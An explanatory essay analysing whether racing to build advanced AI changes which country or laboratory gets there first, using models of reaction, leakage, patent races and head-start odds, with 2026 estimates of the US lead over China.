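# Does racing change who reaches advanced AI first?

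## The argument for racing and the step it leaves unexamined

The AI race is the competition to be first to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Most discussion of it concerns the United States and China, though the companies that build the systems also compete. Racing means speeding up one's own AI development to build advanced AI before a rival does. People who recommend racing want a particular country or laboratory (the preferred side) to be first, and usually fear what another (the rival) would do with the technology.

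Writers disagree about where the race ends. Some say it ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they often define more strictly than advanced AI, as a system that matches or beats the best humans at every intellectual task. Others say it ends at superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of a race, and its editors point to an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that distinguishes five races between the United States and China alone.

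### The premises and the people who hold them

Underneath the different finish lines the argument is much the same:

1. Advanced AI is feasible and may come soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a very large advantage over everyone who does not.
3. The preferred side would use that advantage better than the rival would.
4. A rival is close behind, or soon could be.
5. So the preferred side should speed up.

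Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supports the second premise by comparing the military advantage from superintelligence to the one in the Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as great an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly. For the third premise, he argues that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent because he could rely on robotic police and near-perfect lie detection instead of soldiers who might mutiny. For the fourth, he argues that China can "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China added about as much electricity capacity in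 a decade as the United States has in total, and he considers American laboratories easy to infiltrate.

Official bodies took up the same language within months. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and top priority for the project in defence procurement. All twelve members voted for the report. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of them, described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China. The Commission's enthusiasm for the project may have been brief. Its public priorities a year later, as listed in The Tribune's *US-China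 Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, include a "Quantum First" goal but no AGI programme, though one high-priority item on the technology race with China is in a classified annex.

The race framing continued to grow. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. President Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had already estimated that lead at six to nine months and said that overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White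 House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

People dispute several of these premises. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, argues that the second is false for ordinary technologies, even important ones. He notes that nobody can say who won the electricity race, and that every developed country has electricity. He thinks AI has a finish line only if systems start improving themselves so fast that a side just short of the threshold effectively has nothing. That disagreement depends on whether AI could confer a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Even if all four premises are true, though, the conclusion does not follow.

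### The missing premise

The fifth line follows from the fourth only if speeding up makes the preferred side more likely to arrive first, or at least lengthens its lead. But in AI development, one side's effort can also speed up its rival. The rival may see the acceleration and respond with more money and people, or it may copy or steal the work. The claim sounds too obvious to need defending because it holds in a foot race, where one runner's effort does not normally speed up the other.

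The academic literature has mostly not examined this step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development "and thereby achieve AGI faster than other actors." The word "thereby" contains the unexamined claim that acceleration changes the order of arrival. They list four assumptions behind the view, roughly the first four premises above, but this claim is not among them. They object mainly that a race carries catastrophic risks and that the winner might not be able to dominate, though they also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

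They also present the proponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If neither side races, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the ordering of the numbers matters. But the 4 and the 0 make sense only if the side that races alone reaches advanced AI first. If a rival is nine months behind and racing would gain it four months, a leader that declined to race would still arrive five months ahead, so 0 is probably the wrong number for the leader. If the right number is above 2, racing is no longer the leader's best reply to a racing rival.

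Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, comes closer. He splits the racing argument into four theses that advocates usually combine: that AI could in principle give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can realistically build such AI soon enough, and that trying to is its best option even if rivals react. He points out that the third thesis supports a national project only if one treats the United States as an isolated entity. The fourth includes the rival's reaction, but as one drawback to weigh in an overall judgment. One can ask a narrower question without settling whether racing is wise: how much of each month gained would the rival's reaction cancel?

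### Order, date and margin

Speed can change the order of arrival (who is first), the date of the first arrival, and the margin (how many months the winner leads by). Discussions of "winning" tend to conflate these, but they can change independently. The table below shows this with invented figures, counting months from today.

| Case | Preferred side arrives | Rival arrives | First | Date of first arrival | Margin |
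|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start A: preferred side ahead | month 36 | month 45 | preferred side | month 36 | 9 months |
| From A, both sides gain 6 months | month 30 | month 39 | preferred side | month 30 | 9 months |
| From A, the rival loses 6 months | month 36 | month 51 | preferred side | month 36 | 15 months |
| Start B: preferred side behind | month 39 | month 36 | rival | month 36 | 3 months |
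| From B, preferred side gains 3 months and rival loses 3 | month 36 | month 39 | preferred side | month 36 | 3 months |

Only the date changes when both sides gain six months, and only the margin changes when the rival is delayed. In the last row only the order changes, but that requires both delaying the rival and speeding up the preferred side. Speeding up the preferred side alone cannot change the order without also bringing the first arrival forward, because to overtake, that side must arrive before the rival would have.

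The distinction matters because the published arguments for speed rely on different effects of it. Trump's slogan is about order. Aschenbrenner cares about order too, but much of his essay concerns margin. He argues that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let the United States pause for safety work at a critical moment. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that the dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable. Her argument is about date, as is one that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe without endorsing, that if advanced AI will cure diseases, it is better to have the cures sooner. Someone persuaded by either of these arguments about date has a reason to accelerate even if acceleration never changes who is first.

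Sacks's warning mixes two of the quantities, because his six to nine months is a margin but he fears losing first place. By his own figures, a rule that delayed American laboratories by two months would still leave the United States four to seven months ahead, even if Chinese laboratories lost no time. The smaller margin would be a real loss, and it may also lower the chance of finishing first, since either side may run late, but it is much less serious than losing the race.

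### What is left of a month gained

The lead is the number of months by which the rival is expected to reach the same capability later than the preferred side; it is negative if the preferred side is behind. When the preferred side gains a month, the rival may gain part of that month too. The reaction share is the part the rival gains because it responds by speeding up. The leakage share is the part it gains because it copies, learns from or steals the advance. What remains is the retained share, and only this lengthens the lead:

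retained share = 1 − reaction share − leakage share

new lead = old lead + (months gained × retained share)

Suppose the preferred side starts nine months ahead and speeds up by six. The rival, alarmed, speeds up by one month and gains another from copying. The reaction and leakage shares are each one sixth, the retained share is two thirds, and the lead grows from nine months to thirteen. If the reaction and leakage shares add up to one, both sides arrive six months earlier and the lead stays at nine. The shares can also add up to more than one, and then the preferred side shortens its own lead by speeding up. This could happen if the rival is an alarmed government with a lot of unused capacity.

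How much of the preferred side's gain leaks to its rival depends on the source of that gain. Compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, consists of chips and power stations, which a spy cannot send electronically. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a file, and whoever holds them can run the model. Research ideas are even easier to pass on. Aschenbrenner thinks that a conversation of about an hour could convey the algorithmic recipe for a frontier system, and that unless American laboratories lock down soon, China will be able to steal the key ideas and match American capabilities. This implies a leakage share near one for algorithmic progress. That is surprising in the best-known case for racing, since progress that leaks adds little to a lead. Aschenbrenner seems to see the problem, because the measure he urges "most of all"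 is security at the laboratories.

The Action Plan has a similar tension. On the page introducing it, the White House promises to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", which amounts to promising less leakage. The same page lists encouraging open-weight AI among its measures for faster innovation. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, including adversaries, so a month's lead gained this way is hard to keep. There are other reasons to want such models, such as getting the world to build on American technology.

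### Two contests at once

The preferred side in a race can be a laboratory as well as a country. In Alexander's version of the argument, if someone learns how to make advanced AI reliably do what its designers intend, companies that care about this should reach the dangerous threshold before companies that do not. Aschenbrenner gives an example of a laboratory's lead shrinking. OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but a year and a half later, after Google had concentrated its efforts, Google was a serious competitor again. He uses the example to argue that China could catch up in the same way. It also illustrates a reaction share, although it does not show how much of Google's effort ChatGPT caused.

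The retained share may differ between the two contests. When an idea passes from one American company to another, the first company loses its lead, but the American lead over China stays the same. And companies that race only against each other still bring forward the date when their country reaches advanced AI. This difference helps explain the dispute of September 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, while Trump rejected it as a threat to the American position against China. A joint slowdown could leave the order among American companies unchanged, but it would shorten the American lead over China unless China also slowed, either by agreement or because it had fewer new American advances to copy. Amodei also asked for negotiations with China, so he had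 not overlooked the contest between countries.

### What the rival would have done otherwise

Observing the rival's behaviour is not enough to determine any of these shares. If China builds more data centres after the United States does, some of that building may be a response and some may have happened anyway, and only the response belongs in the reaction share. Determining the shares requires comparing the rival's actual pace with the pace it would have kept if the preferred side had not sped up.

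Advocates of racing usually deal with this, as Mateusz notes, by asserting that China would race anyway. If they are right, the reaction share is small and their case is stronger than their critics allow. But there is little evidence that they are. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would pursue AI for world domination, and found more official interest in particular applications. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the Commission offered no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American intelligence agencies sound more alarmed. In their 2026 threat assessment, they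 call China the "most capable competitor" and say it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The two judgements are compatible, because a government can want the world's leading AI industry without running a crash programme for superintelligence. Such a government would still have room to speed up.

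Aschenbrenner expected China to make its full effort later, "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and he expected dramatic leaps in AI capability and exploding revenues to prompt it. If so, American speed is part of what spurs China to race. He could fairly reply that commercial competition would produce those leaps anyway, so a deliberate push by Washington would change only when China responds. That may be true, but the same competition already supplies much of the American speed, so the push should be credited only with the months it adds. A rival already working as hard as it can is unable to speed up in response, but it can still copy.

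## How months gained turn into a chance of winning

Nobody knows exactly when either side will build advanced AI, so a lead is only a forecast. A side that expects to arrive nine months before its rival can still lose if its own work stalls or the rival gets lucky. Speeding up can therefore, at most, improve a side's chance of being first. The size of that improvement depends on the rule that converts effort, or months, into a probability.

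Economists who study contests use two kinds of rule to relate each party's success to the resources the parties commit. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) observed that the literature had usually made success depend on the ratio of those resources, and that it could depend on the difference instead. The choice of rule determines what a rival has to do to keep up. Under a ratio rule, a rival answers a 20% increase with a 20% increase of its own, while under a difference rule applied to arrival dates, it has to match the months gained.

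### A race without memory

The standard ratio rule comes from the economics of patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled firms competing for a prize that goes only to the first to make a discovery. Each firm's spending determines its hazard rate, the rate at which it makes the discovery at any moment given that it has not made it yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 1/60 a month has roughly one chance in sixty of succeeding in a given month, and waits sixty months on average. If hA is the preferred side's hazard rate and hB is the rival's, the chance P that the preferred side is first is

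P = hA / (hA + hB)

The chance that neither side has succeeded by month t is e^(−(hA + hB)t), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying this by hA gives the rate at which the preferred side wins at that moment, and adding up over all moments gives the formula for its chance of winning, hA / (hA + hB). On the same assumptions, the average wait until somebody succeeds is 1 / (hA + hB) months.

Suppose both sides have a rate of 1/60 per month, so the race is even and the first arrival comes after 30 months on average. If the preferred side raises its rate by 20%, its chance of winning, P, rises to 1.2 / 2.2, or 54.5%, and the average wait falls to 27.3 months. If the rival matches the increase, P returns to 50% and the wait falls to 25 months, about 17% less than at the start. If the rival raises its rate by only 10%, the preferred side keeps part of its gain, with a 52.2% chance of winning.

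If two sides start with equal rates and one raises its rate by 20%, its chance of winning rises by only four and a half percentage points, even if the rival doesn't respond. A side needs three times its rival's rate to win three times out of four. Loury also assumed diminishing returns beyond a certain level of spending, so a firm that already spends heavily must raise its budget by more than 20% to raise its rate by 20%.

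Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, kept Loury's formula for P but changed how firms pay for research. Loury's firms pay once, at the outset. Lee and Wilde added a running cost that lasts until somebody succeeds, so a faster competitor also shortens the time for which a firm expects to pay. As more competitors enter, each firm invests less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's. Whether a rival will match an increase in investment therefore depends on its costs and motives, which the formula doesn't include. Neither model allows for reactions during the race, because each firm chooses its investment only once, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*.

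The larger problem is that a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of success, so "no firm can ever pull ahead", as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues write in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. If neither side has succeeded after three years, both are back where they began. Suppose the preferred side in the even race raises its rate by 20% for one year and then drops back. There is a 36% chance that somebody succeeds during that year, and if so, the preferred side wins 54.5% of the time. Otherwise the race is even again, so the preferred side's overall chance of winning is 51.6%.

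Because Loury's model has no memory, the favourite's chance of having won is also the same whether the first discovery comes early or late. With a real lead, the date would matter. If somebody built advanced AI next month, it would almost certainly be the side everyone expected to be nine months ahead.

AI developers keep their chips, trained models and experienced staff from one year to the next, so the memoryless race describes them poorly. It fits better if the last step to advanced AI is a single insight that anyone might have at any time. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, generalised the model by giving each firm a hazard rate with two parts:

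h = λu + γz^ψ

Here u is the firm's current effort and z is the knowledge it has accumulated. The constants λ and γ measure how much each contributes, and ψ determines whether additional knowledge brings rising or falling returns. When γ is zero, the model reduces to the memoryless race. When γ is above zero, a year of extra research keeps improving a firm's chances afterwards, but extra effort has a smaller effect at first. If half of a firm's hazard rate comes from accumulated knowledge, working 20% harder raises today's rate by only 10%.

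Memory can also make a small head start decisive. In one of the models that Fudenberg and colleagues built, a firm's chance of succeeding at any moment depends only on its experience, so a firm that starts slightly earlier stays ahead for as long as both continue. The later firm could still win by luck, but it drops out at once because they assume that research is profitable for one firm and unprofitable for two that both persist to the end. A government that fears its rival's victory would probably not drop out for that reason, so it seems safer to assume that a lead in a contest between countries improves the odds of winning without ending the race.

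### Odds from a head start

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a difference rule to AI laboratories. In his baseline, three laboratories go through a takeoff period that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, a stricter endpoint than advanced AI. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months. AI also helps with the research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the beginning. When the share used for making models more capable is 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

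Gan's laboratories have reasons both to hurry and to slow down. An earlier arrival brings their profits forward and improves their odds of winning a prize, which represents commercial leadership. But faster progress raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the profits of all three. The part that matters here is the rule for the prize. If a laboratory arrives m months before a rival, its odds against that rival (its chance of winning divided by the rival's) are

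odds = e^(κm)

κ (kappa) measures how much each month of head start matters. At zero, the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, and when κ is very large, whoever arrives first almost always wins. Gan's baseline value is 0.075, so each month of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of a single rival then wins 71% of the time. Against two equally placed rivals, it wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

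The formula uses only the differences between arrival dates, so if every laboratory arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds change. If one laboratory gains three months while its rival gains two, its odds improve as much as if it alone had gained one month.

These percentages are chances of winning the commercial prize, not of arriving first. Gan treats the arrival dates as certain once the laboratories have chosen their research shares, so the laboratory with the earliest date always arrives first. It may still lose the prize, because customers may switch to a model that comes out later. A laboratory with a year's head start over one rival has a 71% chance of winning the prize. The same curve could give the chance of arriving first if the dates themselves were uncertain, but κ would then measure that uncertainty, and there is no reason why it should be 0.075.

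Gan gets the value of 0.075 for κ by assuming that racing laboratories put half of their compute into research, and working backwards to the κ that would make this their best choice. The value is therefore not a measurement of how markets reward a head start. In his baseline scenario, laboratories at that speed give up an 8.3% cut in danger (on his measure) for each month they save. Impatience for profit and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds can together explain giving up 0.75%, so the prize has to explain the rest.

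The answer therefore changes with the other assumptions. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's value. Since his method fixes only the product of κ and this fraction, a prize half as large would double κ to 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply the odds by six. He also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In his alternative case of 25%, the same equations give a κ of about 0.01, and a year's head start would multiply the odds by only 1.12. It's odd that the commercial value of being a year ahead depends so heavily on how dangerous the technology is. This happens because if racing is less dangerous, a smaller reward is enough to explain why laboratories do it. Gan calls his numbers an illustrative scenario, so the figure of 2.5 is best treated as an example of how the formula works.

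### What extra compute buys in months

Gan's model also relates the share of compute that a laboratory spends on research to when it reaches advanced AI. This relationship does not depend on κ, and is more useful for judging a policy of racing. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1. The table gives arrival times for other shares, along with the laboratory's chance of winning the prize against two rivals that stay at 50%, with κ at 0.075.

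| Share of compute spent on research | Months to arrival | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 | 39% |
| 50% | 18.0 | 33% |
| 25% | 22.1 | 27% |
| 12.5% | 26.6 | 21% |

Raising the research share from 50% to 95% saves 3.4 months. The share cannot go higher because the laboratory must keep 5% for safety, and at 95% nothing is left to serve customers.

The returns are this low for two reasons. First, Gan assumes, without estimating it from data, that a laboratory needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast. If compute stayed fixed, halving the research share would therefore stretch 18 months to about 25.5. Second, compute keeps growing during the delay, so the slower laboratory has more chips in the later stages than the faster one had, which reduces the time to 22.1 months.

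A side that races by moving more of its compute into research will therefore probably gain less time than the increase suggests. The numbers could be wrong in either direction. If progress responded more strongly to compute, or compute grew more slowly, the same change would save more months.

### A lead with a margin of error

People who argue about the race between countries usually quote a lead in months, and many would admit that the figure is uncertain. A bell curve is the simplest way to turn such a lead into a probability of winning. The inputs used here are illustrative, so the results are not estimates of anyone's real chances.

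Let L be the expected lead in months. The actual gap may turn out larger or smaller, and may be negative, in which case the rival is first. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the gap, a measure of how far it typically falls from L. If the possible gaps follow a bell curve, the chance that the preferred side is first is

P = Φ(L / σ)

where Φ (capital phi) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. Φ(0) is 50%, so a side with no lead has an even chance. Φ(1) is 84%, so a lead as large as the uncertainty wins about five times out of six.

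Now suppose the preferred side speeds up by a months. If r is the retained share (what is left after reaction and leakage), the new chance is

P = Φ((L + a × r) / σ)

If the preferred side leads by seven months, which is within the range David Sacks gave for the United States, and the uncertainty is twelve months, it starts with a 72.0% chance of winning. The table shows what happens if it then speeds up by three months.

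| Retained share | New lead (months) | Chance of being first | First arrival comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 79.8% | 2.3 months |
| 30% | 7.9 | 74.5% | 2.8 months |
| 0% | 7.0 | 72.0% | 3.0 months |
| −30% | 6.1 | 69.4% | 3.3 months |

The preferred side's chance of being first rises by almost eight percentage points if it keeps all the months it gains, and by two and a half if it keeps 30% of them. In the last row, the rival gains more than the preferred side, so speeding up reduces the preferred side's chance of being first.

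Racing brings the first arrival of advanced AI much closer in every row. Even with full retention, it comes 2.3 months sooner on average, because the preferred side was already the likely winner and now wins earlier. The average is below three months because in some cases the rival still wins and arrives no sooner than before. As the retained share falls, racing changes the winner less often and brings the date forward more. With these inputs, a supporter of racing who hopes to retain 30% would bring advanced AI forward by almost three months to gain one extra win in forty.

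That might still be a good trade for someone who thinks the rival's victory would be a disaster and doesn't mind an earlier date. The two effects come together, and the retained share determines how much of one comes with a given amount of the other.

The result also depends on σ, the uncertainty in the gap. If σ is six months, the preferred side starts with an 88% chance of winning, and three fully retained months raise it to 95%. If σ is 24 months, the same three months raise the chance from 61% to 66%. Extra months raise the chance least when σ is so large that luck mostly decides the outcome, or so small that the leader is already almost certain to win.

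σ is hard to estimate because forecasters publish their uncertainty about dates, not about the gap between the two sides. For the takeoff period in Gan's model, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Much of that uncertainty affects both sides equally. If the last steps turn out to be hard, they will be hard in both countries, which may not change who arrives first.

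The chance of being first therefore depends heavily on how closely the two dates move together. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of 24 months. If the dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 34 months, and a lead of seven months gives only a 58% chance of being first. For the gap to have the 12-month standard deviation used in the table, the dates must have a correlation of almost 0.9. Choosing a small σ means assuming that most of what could delay one side would also delay the other.

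### Where the bell curve misleads

The formula keeps σ the same when the preferred side speeds up, which is probably wrong when the rival gains by copying. A rival that can only copy has to wait for the leader to finish, so it might arrive a few weeks later but can't arrive first. The bell curve would treat that small lead as a nearly even race. Leakage to such a rival therefore reduces the leader's margin more than its chance of finishing first. A rival that copies the leader's early advances but makes the last ones itself could still overtake.

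Using a single retained share also assumes that the rival responds equally to every month gained. Real reactions can come all at once. Doraszelski gives the example of the public Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a company, Celera Genomics, challenged it in 1998. By his account, Celera still finished a draft first. Suppose a rival seven months behind ignores the first two months its opponent gains, but responds to a third with a crash programme that saves it six. If σ is twelve months, speeding up by two months raises the preferred side's chance of winning from 72% to 77%, but speeding up by three lowers it to 63%. An average retained share would hide this difference.

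With more than two racers, the preferred side has to beat all of them. If it has a 72% chance against each of two rivals, its chance of beating both is somewhere between 52% and 72%. The figure depends on how often the same event decides both contests, such as a delay to the preferred side that lets both rivals pass it. When the racers are countries, using the date of each country's fastest laboratory avoids some of this complication, though the fastest laboratory may change during the race.

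If both sides speed up by the same percentage, the side with further to go gains more months. Suppose the preferred side expects to arrive in 30 months and the rival in 39, and both start working 20% faster. They now expect to arrive in 25 and 32.5 months. The preferred side has gained five months and the rival six and a half, so the lead has shrunk from nine months to seven and a half. The reaction share is 1.3 and the retained share is −0.3.

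In the memoryless race this would not affect the preferred side's chance, because both hazard rates have risen in the same proportion. The bell curve gives the same answer only if σ also shrinks, from twelve months to ten. That would be reasonable if faster work shortened every possible delay, but some delays, such as connecting a data centre to the grid, may not get shorter when researchers work faster. In that case σ shrinks by a smaller proportion than the lead, and a leader whose rival matches its efforts percentage for percentage becomes slightly more likely to lose.

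## What more speed is worth to a side already ahead

Extra months are worth more to a side that is level with its rival than to one that is years ahead, so the value of racing depends partly on the current gap. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead over China at anywhere from a few weeks to about nine months. Most of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### The gap in months

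The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

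A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, and then drops all at once. In mid-December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old, so an estimate made that week would have been a month above the average. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time, is about six points wide. The world's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so six points is about five months of progress.

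The American government makes its own estimates at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with a method borrowed from school testing. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ (theta) solves a question of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

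CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the new model's ability with that of earlier American models. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

In DeepSeek's own report, the same model looked as capable as American models that were only two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics exams, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in other programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. But outsiders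 cannot check an unpublished test, and CAISI is part of one of the two governments in the race.

The gap also differs from skill to skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched one released four months earlier. Small choices in testing also affect the scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

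The best case for saying that China has caught up is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whom the Chamber cites, thought the model had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3. If we count back as Epoch does, China was only about five weeks behind on this index.

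scaling01 doubts that the headline scores settle the matter, and there are two good reasons for doubt. One is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes. They found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. The other is how quickly the ranking changed. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth, behind new American models, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. The same count from the release of Fable 5 would by then have given a gap of about three months.

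### The gap in score

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026. It concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", Business Today reports. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from about 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The 3% figure comes from the LiveBench tests, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

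Less than two months later, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, or 28% less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and notes that American companies had released stronger models in the meantime and that Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Such a quick swing from 3% to 28% mostly shows how much a percentage depends on the test used.

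Converting a gap in score into months requires knowing how fast the best score is rising. The 2.3 points between the two models on LiveBench would be worth about three months if the best score rose by nine points a year, but about nine months if it rose by three. Scores close to a test's maximum tend to rise slowly, so a small gap there can mean a long delay. On the mathematics exams in CAISI's evaluation, for example, strong and weaker models alike score close to 100%.

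A gap in score can also make the delay look longer than it is. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of China and the United States. But at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The measured delay can be shorter because the frontier advances in jumps. On Epoch's index, the best available model scored about 150 from August 2025 until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. A rival's model with a score of 150 would have been level with the frontier on 17 November and three points behind on 19 November, even though the frontier had passed it only a day earlier.

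All these estimates date a model from its public release, but the race to build advanced AI ends when somebody has it, even if they haven't released it. If American laboratories hold a new model for four months before release and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one, the real lead is three months longer than the release dates suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds two months to the lead for this reason. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's own estimate, since outsiders rarely know when a laboratory finished a model.

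Estimates from the end of 2026 agree closely on how far China trails the United States. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months before adding anything for unreleased models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Tom's Hardware gives six to seven months, possibly growing to nine as Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and American models. ChinaTalk and Tom's Hardware both rely on Epoch, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but CAISI arrived at six to eight months with different methods. About seven months therefore seems a fair estimate of the lead in released models, or about nine with ChinaTalk's addition for unreleased ones. The lead will still be seven months when advanced AI arrives only if China keeps reaching each level of capability seven months after the United States.

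### The falling value of extra months

The bell-curve rule, P = Φ(L / σ), shows how the value of extra speed changes with the lead L. The table uses an uncertainty σ of twelve months and a hypothetical three-month gain that the preferred side keeps in full.

| Starting position | Chance of being first | After gaining three months | First arrival comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | 2.3% | 4.0% | 0.1 months |
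| 12 months behind | 15.9% | 22.7% | 0.6 months |
| Level | 50.0% | 59.9% | 1.6 months |
| 7 months ahead | 72.0% | 79.8% | 2.3 months |
| 12 months ahead | 84.1% | 89.4% | 2.6 months |
| 24 months ahead | 97.7% | 98.8% | 2.9 months |

Speeding up by three months raises a side's chance of finishing first by almost ten percentage points if it starts level, because close finishes are then most common and a few months often decide them. The gain is 7.8 points for a side with a seven-month lead and about one point for a side with a 24-month lead. A side two years behind gains almost as little, since it would usually lose anyway.

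The last column shows how much the date of the first advanced AI changes when a side speeds up. If that side is far behind, the date hardly changes, because its rival will probably get there first anyway. If it is far ahead, advanced AI arrives nearly the full three months sooner. Of all the positions in the table, a long lead is where racing changes the date most and the winner least. A side with a seven-month lead brings advanced AI forward by about nine days for each percentage point it adds to its chance of arriving first. With a two-year lead, it brings advanced AI forward by almost three months per point.

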